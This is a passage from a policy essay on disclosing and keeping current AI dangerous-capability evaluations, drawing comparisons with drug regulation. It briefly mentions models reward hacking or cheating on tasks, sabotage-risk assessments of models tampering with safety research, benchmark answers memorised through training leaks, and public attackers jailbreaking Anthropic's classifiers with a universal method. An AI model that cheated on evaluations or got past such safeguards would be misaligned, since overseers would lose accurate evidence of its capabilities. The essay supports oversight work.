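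### One biological evaluation, line by line

Suppose the developer of Alder, the imaginary model that received five updates in six months, tests it for biological risk. The evaluation has 40 tasks, ten for each stage (A to D) of a hypothetical attack. Human experts try the same tasks without the model. Before the test, the developer decided to add safeguards if Alder's average score was higher than the experts'. Each figure below is an average over several attempts.

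| Stage | Experts | Alder |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 90% |
| B | 60% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 70% |
| D | 50% | 8% |
| Average | 55% | 62% |

Alder exceeds the threshold, so the developer adds the safeguards. It must then decide who can see each part of the evaluation. One reasonable division would be:

| Part | Public | Vetted researchers | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task list | Number and format of tasks, one redacted example | All tasks, in a supervised reading room | All tasks |
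| Prompts | Tools, time limits and number of attempts | Prompts without the most dangerous passages | All prompts and transcripts |
| Expert baseline | Number of experts, their training and average score | Scores by stage | Each expert's answers, without names |
| Score | Average and margin of error | Scores by stage | Every answer and grade |
| Threshold | The figure, the date the developer set it and the consequence | Same, with the full reasoning | Same, with the full reasoning |

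If the task list is secret, the public can't judge whether the tasks resemble the steps of a real attack. A redacted example helps a little. McCaslin and colleagues provide an invented one that removes the pathogen's name and roughly 1,000 words of laboratory procedure, but still states how long the cuts are and how hard the question is compared with the rest of the test. Vetted researchers can read every task but can't quote them, so other scientists have to trust their judgement.

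Besides business and public safety, developers have another reason to keep tasks private. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that published questions may contaminate a dataset. A later model could learn the answers in training and score well without having the ability. This reason no longer applies once the developer retires the test, and publishing a single example does little damage.

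A prompt that gets Alder to help with a dangerous task might also work on another company's model, so the public shouldn't see it. But a reader without the prompts has trouble telling a weak model from a weak test. The public version should at least include how many attempts Alder had and whether its safeguards were on. The vetted researchers can't repeat the test exactly without the missing passages, but they could write their own prompts and compare the results.

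Publishing the baseline experts' training and average score would hardly help an attacker, but without them the public can't tell whether 62% is alarming. A "PhD-level" expert in the wrong field could do badly on these tasks, which would make Alder look more dangerous than it is.

The average score is fairly safe to publish on its own, but it doesn't show how scores differ between stages. If an attack needs all four stages and each score is the chance of completing that stage, Alder working alone would succeed 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.08 = 4% of the time, compared with 9% for the experts, even though Alder has the higher average. But an expert who used Alder for stages A to C and did stage D unaided would succeed 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, nearly three times as often as an expert working alone.

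This calculation is crude, since test scores aren't real probabilities of success and the stages may not be independent, but the regulator still needs the scores by stage to see where the danger is. The same scores would help an attacker by showing which skills Alder can supply and which ones the attacker needs to find elsewhere. The stage names and the scores may each be harmless alone, but together they are a guide to using the model, so the public doesn't get to see the figures that best explain the risk.

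The public should see the threshold in full. An attacker learns little from it, since the developer will announce the additional safeguards anyway. If the threshold were secret, the developer could raise it after seeing Alder's score and claim that the model had passed.

The regulator gets everything in this example, but it may not if some of the tasks come from a classified source. It might then have a score it can't reproduce. If it does hold the complete file, it needs secure storage and cleared staff, and those staff can't freely ask an outside biologist whether a task is realistic.

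### When "hazard" hides embarrassment

If Alder's developer had made a mistake in stage D, such as giving the model a broken tool, and did not want to admit it, the developer could redact the results for that stage and cite public safety. Readers could not tell this redaction from one that hid instructions for making a weapon.

Companies have hidden safety problems before. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A company's claim that publication would be dangerous can be even harder to challenge than a claim of commercial confidentiality. Anyone who demands publication may look reckless, and few outsiders have both the expertise and the permission to read what the company removed.

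Some embarrassing material does deserve protection. Bostrom describes a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, which found that publishing detailed transcripts discouraged members from dissenting and seemed to make the debate worse. Staff at an AI developer might be less frank about a model if they expected their drafts to become public. This is a reason to protect early drafts and perhaps people's names, but not to hide test results. FDA reviewers still disagree with one another even though the agency publishes their disagreements.

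Charnock and colleagues concede that no disclosure scheme can fully remove developers' worries about their reputation. A high-level summary can limit the public damage, but a regulator who sees the details may still object to what the company is doing. They reply that finding problems early is in the developer's own interest, which is probably true in the long run but less persuasive to a team about to launch a product.

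#### California's rule on redactions

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows a developer to redact the documents it must publish where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. In the published version, the developer must describe the character of any redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

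Embarrassment isn't on the list, so a developer that wanted to hide a mistake would have to give a false reason in public. That might violate the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The developer also has to keep the original text, so investigators could later compare it with the stated reason.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an approach in which companies disclose evidence about their practices and government bodies can verify their claims. But the law's redaction rule provides little verification. It doesn't require any official to read the removed text, and it includes no test of whether the public's need for the information outweighs the developer's reason for removing it. In a law-review commentary, Martinez also finds it uncertain which justifications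 will suffice when a developer removes another company's secrets to comply with other laws.

Describing a redaction can itself be hazardous. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. An attacker who read "we removed a simple way around our virus filter" would learn that one exists. This is a good reason for SB 53 to let developers limit their descriptions, but that allowance also lets a developer with something to hide say very little.

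A larger gap is that the act requires only summaries of a developer's risk assessments and their results. A developer can leave an awkward result out of a summary without having to mark or justify a redaction. The ban on misleading statements would cover the worst omissions, but readers wouldn't know about less serious ones.

#### An outsider checks the redactions

Anthropic has gone further than SB 53 requires by letting METR read the unredacted versions of its sabotage risk reports. These reports assess whether a model might act on its own in ways that later contribute to a catastrophe, for example by tampering with safety research. METR looks at four things:

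- the nature and extent of the redactions
- whether it agrees with the reasons Anthropic gives for them
- whether they strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether the removed text matters to any of METR's disagreements with the report

METR first used these tests on a pilot report about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found the redactions relatively small and, on balance, justified. They covered matters such as how Anthropic filters training data and how its models differ between generations. METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every cut where it occurred, so readers could be confident that nothing else had been removed.

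To judge how capable Opus 4 was, METR relied partly on information missing from the public report, Anthropic's confidential estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into training the model. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the figure but recommended summarising the redacted evidence. Anthropic then added to the public report that it had shared such an estimate with METR. Readers still couldn't check the figure, but they knew what kind of evidence was missing and who had seen it.

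Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 had five redactions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) states that Anthropic labelled four of them as intellectual property and one as public safety. METR found that one of the four labelled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It would have labelled the public safety redaction "public safety and operational security". METR accepted all five redactions but thought Anthropic could publish part of one redacted passage with little downside.

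These corrections are small, but an ordinary reader of the public report couldn't have made them. They also suggest that business reasons can account for most of the redactions even in a report about catastrophic risk. A report on biological weapons would probably have a different mix of reasons.

METR's balancing test suits the commercial redactions better than the public-safety one. When Anthropic protects a training method, its own interest competes with society's, but society has an interest on both sides when the redacted information could help an attacker. In that case, a reviewer should compare the harm that publication might cause with the harm that might follow if other researchers never see the information.

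The most important limit of METR's review is that it covered only text Anthropic had written into the report and then redacted. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions privately, and METR didn't assess whether it was appropriate to leave those answers out of the report. Some were important, such as Anthropic's disclosure that an automated scan for bad incentives in Opus 4.6's training had failed on 4% of the training environments. Anthropic had done a basic human review of those environments, which substantially reduced METR's concern. The redacted passages, by contrast, had little influence on METR's conclusions. A reviewer who checks only redactions could therefore miss more important omissions, and SB 53's rule has the same weakness.

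A redaction review also has to be updated when the document changes. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and promised an updated review if changes to the public version materially affected its opinions. Anthropic invited METR to do this work, and another developer could choose not to invite a reviewer. A regulator could make an independent review a condition of withholding information.

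### How much of the method is dangerous?

Developers can disclose most details of how they run an evaluation without compromising safety. The STREAM standard has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues refined with comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria cover details that wouldn't reveal how to make a weapon, such as the number of questions, who graded the answers, which version of the model the developer tested, how many times it ran the test, and how it recruited the human experts.

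Reed and colleagues used STREAM to assess three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that at least one report fully or partly met 16 of the 23 criteria. Any single evaluation did much worse. The best-documented one in the Gemini report fully or partly met only five of the 19 criteria that applied to it.

This pattern is hard to explain as a safety precaution. For instance, all three companies used a version of the same virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals and no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. When one company has already published a type of detail, another can't easily claim that it is too dangerous to publish.

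Details that are harmless to publish can also change what a result means. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later tested both models in the harder format it recommends, where the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but it could have added a sentence warning readers that the easier format might hide differences between strong models.

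None of the three reports met the other seven criteria, which include giving example questions, describing in full how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and stating what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong. Developers may have good reasons to be careful with the questions and prompts, but it is much harder to see how an attacker could use a statement of what evidence would prove the conclusion wrong.

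STREAM doesn't show that every useful detail is safe to publish. McCaslin and colleagues changed or dropped criteria that experts flagged as potentially sensitive, so the remaining ones are harmless partly by design. The standard also covers only benchmarks, and records of red-teaming exercises or uplift trials could contain much more dangerous material. Models have also improved a great deal since spring 2025. A transcript of a model failing to break into a network may be safe to publish, but a transcript of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's simulated network would describe a complete intrusion.

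When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body such as AISI and include a statement from that body in the model report. The developer then gets the same credit as if it had published the details. A regulator could build on this by requiring developers to publish every item on a standard list unless an independent reviewer agrees that publishing the item would be dangerous for that particular model. Developers would then need a separate reason for each omission, and could no longer withhold the number of questions on a test just by citing "biological risk".

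## How long test results stay valid

The result of an AI evaluation can be of little use to a regulator a few months later, even one with every detail of the test. Drug regulators seldom have this problem. In 1988 the ISIS-2 trial reported that a month of aspirin, started within a day of a suspected heart attack, cut deaths from vascular causes by 23% over five weeks. Doctors still rely on that result because aspirin is still the same molecule and human blood still clots the same way.

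The ways drugs cause harm don't change much. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the list of things that could go wrong is usually manageable. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers have long-established measurements of liver damage. A raised liver enzyme in a 1990s trial means the same thing to a reviewer today as it did then.

Some trial results go out of date. Ciprofloxacin once cured gonorrhoea reliably, but the bacteria evolved resistance, and in 2007 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped recommending it and related antibiotics for that infection. Results can also become less relevant when standard care changes. The ISIS-2 trial found that streptokinase, a drug that dissolves clots, saved more lives than a placebo among patients with suspected heart attacks. That comparison matters much less to a hospital that can now reopen the blocked artery with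 a stent.

Laboratories use cut-offs called breakpoints to judge whether an antibiotic will work against a patient's infection. Breakpoints go out of date faster than the rest of the evidence on the drug, and US law handles them separately. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the FDA keeps them on a website and must consider new standards for them at least every six months. The original trials stay on file, and the drug doesn't need a new approval.

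### Five ways an AI evaluation ages

An AI evaluation can go out of date even if the developer never touches the model.

| What happens | What it does to the old result |
|---|---|
| The test becomes too easy | The score shows only a minimum, and strong models look alike |
| The questions leak into training data | Models trained after the leak score too high |
| Testers get better at elicitation | The old score turns out to be too low |
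| Attackers defeat the safeguards | The developer's claim of protection no longer holds |
| The test proves faulty | The score may be too high or too low |

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, became too easy within 14 months. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that the best model scored about 5% at launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

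The two scores come from different sets of problems. The original tier had 50, and Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) has 43, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. These errors explain little of the rise. Even if they had made 42% of the Tier 4 problems unsolvable, a model that solved 5% of the whole set would have solved only about 9% of the sound ones. The old score is still informative about the 2025 model, but a developer that had set a safety threshold on this test could no longer use it to tell whether a new model was slightly or enormously better than the last one.

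In spring 2026, METR's time-horizon tests could no longer reliably measure the best models. The method needs tasks that those models fail about half the time, and METR had few that were long enough. On 8 May, METR added a notice to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In June, the horizon METR (2026) measured for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR counted cheating.

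METR went about six months without a reliable way to measure the most capable models, until it published an update with much longer tasks on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR can therefore now measure tasks longer than its old limit of 16 hours, although this improvement may be temporary. In the update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

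Open-ended tasks may stay valid longer as tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. But people have to grade such work, which is slower and leaves more room for disagreement than running code against a set of checks.

Better elicitation can make an old score look too low. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page notes that Epoch "significantly upgraded" its harness for that coding test in February 2026, so a difference between scores from before and after the upgrade may come from the harness. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described the software behind GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score as inaccessible to rival developers. If similar software became public, older models might perform better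 than their dossiers suggest. This is the most worrying way for a dangerous-capability result to become outdated, because the regulator has already accepted a figure that was too low.

Safeguards can fail after passing a hard test. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters against requests for help with dangerous chemistry and similar topics. In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, and none found a single method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a revised version online. Within a week, four people had passed all eight levels, one of them using a single method throughout. The revised version refused fewer harmless requests, so the two results aren't fully comparable. But they do show that withstanding one group of attackers is weak evidence that a safeguard will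 withstand the next.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified results became less valid over time because of both leaks and faults in the test. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model is given the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explained that the ability to complete software tasks autonomously was a key part of one risk level in the company's safety framework, so a defect in this test could affect a safety decision.

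OpenAI had tried to prevent defects by having software engineers review 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and keeping only 500. Eighteen months later, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

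The most common flaw was that tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the bug report, so a model could fix the bug correctly and still fail. Other tests checked for features that weren't requested in the report.

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models found hard. That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500 in the test. If all the others were sound, a model with no inside knowledge of the test could hardly score above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

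Some models did have inside knowledge of the problems. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. It then used GPT-5 to question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some problem descriptions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number.

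The flaws lowered scores and the leaks raised them, so a regulator can't easily correct an old SWE-bench Verified result. Leaks can be a safety problem even though they make a model look more capable than it is, because an inflated score can hide a real increase in capability when a developer compares a newer model with it. Suppose a reference model had memorised some answers and scored 80%, and a new model trained without them also scores 80%. The new model is probably stronger, because it reached the same score without memorised answers. Under the EU Code's rule for similarly safe models, that false match could count towards exempting the new model from external testing.

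In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and warned that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases.

### What happens during a ten-month review

The FDA aims to complete a standard review in ten months. In METR's earlier chart, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every four months. At that rate, it would grow about 5.7-fold (2^2.5) during a ten-month review. If a developer submitted a model with a ten-hour horizon, level with the best at the time, the best models would have a horizon of about 57 hours when the decision arrived.

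The result depends on the doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that the pace may have increased in 2024. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November update.

| Doubling time | Six months | Ten months | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 3.3 times |
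| 4 months | 2.8 times | 5.7 times | 8 times |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 times | 6.9 times | 10.1 times |

The twelve-month column is probably the fairest comparison for a newly trained model. It applies to drugs with a new active ingredient, for which the FDA's ten months start only after a 60-day filing period.

The calculation uses METR's doubling time, which is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the chart to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, whereas one plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 10% change in a four-month doubling time would put the ten-month growth factor between 4.8 and 6.9. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether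 METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the result.

The pace of AI progress could also change during a review. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR concluded on 5 November that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tests was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much to trust that estimate.

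A time horizon 5.7 times as long doesn't make models 5.7 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are mostly software work with clear answers, and METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what models do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

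OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives Naam's objection good support. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. These tasks are far shorter than a working week. Even on this more realistic measure, a reviewer who relied on the March figure seven months later would have expected half the actual success rate.

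If nobody alters the weights of the model under review or the software around it, the model can do the same things at the end of the ten months as at the beginning. But by then other people may have built better harnesses for it, attackers may have learned to defeat its filters, and testers may have found that one of the evaluations in the dossier was broken. The reviewer would be basing the decision on how well people could use and test the model ten months earlier.

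Delay can also make a model less worrying, because refusing it protects the public less once a more capable model is free to download. The security rules in the European Commission's Code of Practice reflect this by exempting a model from the duty to protect its weights if a more capable model's weights are publicly available.

The developer might no longer want to sell the model by the time the regulator finished reviewing it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and had released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by Thanksgiving, as the newsletter writer thezvi mentions in *AI #196*. A ten-month review that started on 3 September would end in July 2027.

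A much shorter review would keep up better with the frontier. At a four-month doubling time, the frontier advances only about 19% in the 30 days that the US executive order of June 2026 allows. But a METR time-horizon evaluation alone takes at least one to two weeks, because METR has to choose a harness, run about 1,000 attempts, and have people check the suspicious ones. Uplift trials take longer. An AI regulator would do better to settle the test methods with the developer while the model is in training, so the final review covers mainly the results.

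### Keeping the dossier current

Measure 7.2 of the EU's Code requires a developer to state in its Model Report the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, Measure 7.6 requires an update. This is a good rule if the conditions are specific. Alder, the imaginary model in the biological evaluation, scored 8% on stage D. Its developer could write that the case fails if Alder scores above 20% on that stage with any publicly available harness, or if someone gets dangerous answers past the filter in more than 1% of attempts. Anyone with suitable access could check either condition. If the developer instead wrote "major advances in elicitation", nobody could tell when the condition had been met. The Code doesn't set a standard for how precise the conditions must be.

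Measure 7.6 also covers problems the developer didn't foresee. The developer must update the report when new developments materially improve the state of the art in evaluation, cast doubt on how well the old tests predict behaviour outside the test, or otherwise suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate. OpenAI's audit would probably have triggered this duty for any developer whose case relied heavily on SWE-bench Verified.

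The weakness is in the timing. A developer must finish an update before it offers a model it has deliberately changed, but when a test method improves, the developer only has to act within "a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. A developer with a reassuring score also has little reason to look for a better test. The AI Office could help by keeping a public list of evaluations it no longer accepts, so that every developer that had relied on one would get the same notice on the same day.

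Every six months, the Code requires developers to update their reports on the most capable models they have on the market. A developer can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report. That exemption would make sense for a drug, but an AI model's test results can become outdated while the model stays the same, because testing methods improve. When that happens, the developer has no deadline for an update. The regulator then depends on the developer to respond to the better methods, though the developer may not notice, or may not want to notice, that its evidence has aged.

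A developer can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe for every risk. Once the newer model is out, the older one may no longer be among the developer's most capable, so the duty to update every six months can lapse while millions of people still use the older model. The AI Office should tie the duty to how widely people use a model as well as to how its capabilities rank among the developer's models.

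Old evidence can affect newer models too. If a reference model loses its status as safe, the developer has six months to find another suitable reference for each model that depended on it, or to complete the assessments it had skipped. If the frontier doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2.8 in that time.

#### Expiry dates

A regulator could give each test result an expiry date. European drug authorisations are a better precedent than the date on a box of medicine, which mostly reflects how long the chemical stays stable. Under Regulation 726/2004, a new medicine's authorisation lasts five years, and after one renewal it normally has no time limit. If the EU authorises a medicine early on incomplete data, the authorisation lasts only one year at a time.

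For AI, the regulator should put an expiry date on each test result and, at first, leave the model's authorisation in place when a result expires. A score on a cyber capability test, for example, might expire after six months. If the developer hadn't repeated the test with current methods by then, the regulator would treat that capability as unknown and could require stronger safeguards. Facts such as the amount of computing power used in training would never expire.

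Expiry dates have drawbacks. Hospitals or utilities may depend on a model whose developer has gone out of business or lost interest in it. Renewal may become a routine of rerunning the same old test and changing the date. No regulator can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, though defenders could still use a new result to decide what to prepare for. Even so, a fixed date has one major advantage over the Code's other triggers, because the duty applies whether or not the developer admits that anything is wrong.

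#### Retesting old models

Developers can store an old model and retest it with newer methods. Suppose a model scored 20% last year. With this year's harness, it scores 35% and the developer's new model scores 50%. Half of the apparent 30-point improvement came from the harness. Without the retest, the developer might credit all of it to the new model and miss that the old model, which is still on sale, is more capable than its dossier indicates.

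Developers can also use retests to decide how large a safety margin to leave in future. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a margin that accounts for later improvements in capability, weak elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. Suppose a developer adds safeguards when a model scores 55%, and its older models gained ten points on average when it retested them after six months. A new model that scores 48% is below the threshold, but with a ten-point margin it needs the safeguards now.

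Retesting would add work for testers who are already short of time. In August, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time-horizon estimate. A regulator would have to prioritize widely used models and those with open weights.

### Whether constant updates leave a settled record

Reviewers may object that they can't assess a file that keeps changing. A hospital that bought a model in March, or a court deciding whether the developer was negligent, needs to know what the regulator knew in March. A developer could also hide a bad result by replacing it with a better one, or send more revisions than officials can read.

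Drug regulators avoid most of this by keeping the original record separate from current advice. The FDA's 2023 reviews of lecanemab remain unchanged, even though Eisai's label for the drug has changed since then. An AI regulator could do the same by freezing every version of the dossier and adding dated results to it. The Code partly does this by requiring each updated Model Report to have a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why. METR's page is a small working example. It keeps the results from its first set of tasks next to those from the larger second set, and its update log records that METR corrected a statistical mistake on 3 March 2026.

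The worry about workload is more serious. The experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that it would apply to five to 15 developers. If each had two models that needed a report every six months, the AI Office would receive 20 to 60 scheduled updates a year, plus others after incidents, new versions and better tests. The 100-person safety unit that those experts recommended could probably cope if each update clearly marked what had changed, but a much smaller unit would leave most of the updates unread.

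## Test scores without outcomes to check them against

Officials could read all of those updates and still not know how likely a model is to get people killed, because the updates would contain test scores, and researchers have barely begun to find out how such scores relate to harm outside the test.

Drug regulators have long faced this problem, because they often judge a drug by a surrogate endpoint, such as a scan or blood test, instead of by survival or another outcome that matters to patients. Surrogates save time, because doctors can see whether a tumour has shrunk long before they know whether patients live longer. Carpenter and Ezell note that in some areas of medicine the FDA now approves most or all new drugs based on surrogates. But a drug can improve the surrogate without helping the patient.

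### Lecanemab and the amyloid scans

The amyloid scans behind lecanemab's accelerated approval came from Study 201, a trial with 854 treated participants. The drug clearly removed amyloid but missed the trial's main clinical target. According to *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease*, the target was an 80% probability at 12 months that the drug slowed decline by at least a quarter, and the data supported only 64%. The 18-month results looked better, but a protocol change had kept carriers of the ApoE ε4 gene variant out of the highest-dose groups, so the groups differed genetically.

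Study 301, the larger trial behind the traditional approval, gave 898 people lecanemab and 897 a placebo for 18 months. Its main outcome was the CDR-SB, a score from 0 to 18 for memory, judgement and the ability to manage daily life, where higher is worse. Both groups declined, by an average of 1.21 points with lecanemab and 1.66 with placebo. The difference was 0.45 points (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67), or 27% less decline with lecanemab.

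The amyloid scans changed far more than the patients' condition. *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer's Disease* reports a 59-centiloid difference in amyloid between the two groups, on a scale where 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 of people with Alzheimer's disease. Doctors still disagree about what counts as a meaningful benefit, and *The search for clarity regarding "clinically meaningful outcomes" in Alzheimer disease* discusses that debate. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used* opposes the treatment altogether.

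The surrogate correctly predicted the direction of lecanemab's clinical effect, but the FDA couldn't have counted on that. Gantenerumab, another antibody, removed a similar amount of amyloid in two large trials without slowing patients' decline by a statistically significant amount.

### Heart drugs that raised deaths

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system, so the ventricles sometimes contract before they fill with blood. These extra beats can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes how doctors reasoned from this mechanism that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives. The FDA approved one such drug, flecainide, in 1985.

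The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began testing that reasoning in 1987. Before randomising patients, the researchers gave them the drugs and checked that their extra beats went away, so the surrogate had already improved before the main comparison. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 755 patients then received flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, while 743 received a placebo. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months per patient.

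By the final count, 63 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 on placebo (3.5%). Disturbed heart rhythms, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 people on the drugs and 16 on placebo. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of excess deaths, even though that drug suppressed the extra beats too.

People with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so the surrogate (extra beats) was correlated with the outcome (death). Doctors wrongly assumed that a drug that removed the extra beats would also remove the danger. The drugs did remove the extra beats, but they also made other, deadlier rhythms more likely.

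In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid only if it captures a treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Few surrogates meet this standard. In practice, researchers collect many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. Blood pressure passes this test because, across many trials of several types of drug, larger falls in blood pressure went with fewer strokes. This validation requires data on many strokes, heart attacks or deaths, and researchers have to be cautious about extending it to a drug that works in a new way.

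### Capability scores as surrogates

A regulator cares whether a model can answer questions about viruses because someone might use the model to kill people. For that to happen, a person has to want to do it, get the model to cooperate, obtain the materials, do the laboratory work and spread the virus. A biological capability score measures the model's contribution to a few of these steps, so it is a surrogate for the harm.

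To validate a model's test scores, researchers would need to compare them with actual attacks. Deadly biological attacks by individuals or small groups are rare, with or without AI. The anthrax letters of 2001, the best-known American case, killed five people. An AI-assisted attack with mass casualties may never have happened. Researchers therefore can't check whether models with higher scores contribute to more attacks, the way drug researchers checked whether larger falls in blood pressure prevented more strokes.

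Unlike a drug's effect on the liver, the harm from an AI model also depends on hostile people, whose numbers, skills and intentions can change while the model stays the same. If a terrorist group recruits a trained virologist, the same test score may correspond to a much greater danger.

When outcomes are scarce, medicine can run a trial large enough to produce them. CAST was ethical because doctors had good reason to think the drugs would help, and the patients agreed to take part. Nobody could ethically recruit would-be attackers, give half of them a model and compare how many people each group harmed. Researchers have to use volunteers and harmless tasks instead, which are also surrogates, in this case for real attackers and attacks.

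If all of this is right, inferring harm from a test score requires judgement. Anthropic acknowledged this in June 2026, when it assessed Claude Mythos 5. It decided that the model did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

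Carpenter and Ezell connect the problem to a kind of uncertainty that the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign probabilities to them. A drug reviewer can estimate the frequency of liver damage from thousands of patients, but an AI reviewer who lists a biological attack as a risk has no comparable data for estimating its probability. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that AI also carries risks nobody has thought to list, and they compare AI safety tests to financial stress tests, which cover only the scenarios people have imagined. American regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but none included a severe enough fall in house prices.

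An unvalidated surrogate can still be useful when the score is low. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone build one, and for several years developers used low scores to rule out danger. They can no longer do this for the best models. Models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, according to a METR (2026) post by a researcher who helped run a laboratory trial. A high score could mean that a model is dangerous, or that the benchmark leaves out whatever makes an attack difficult.

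Cyber attacks are a partial exception. A model taking over a simulated company network is close to the harmful act itself, and real break-ins happen often enough for researchers to study. Entering a network is still different from seriously damaging an organisation whose staff are trying to stop it, but that gap is much smaller than the one between a virology quiz and an epidemic.

### When 3,000 tests find nothing

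Regulators of both drugs and AI often have to interpret a test in which nothing bad happened. Suppose each patient independently has probability *p* of a side effect. The chance that none of *n* patients has it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest *p* still reasonably consistent with that result, statisticians solve (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*.

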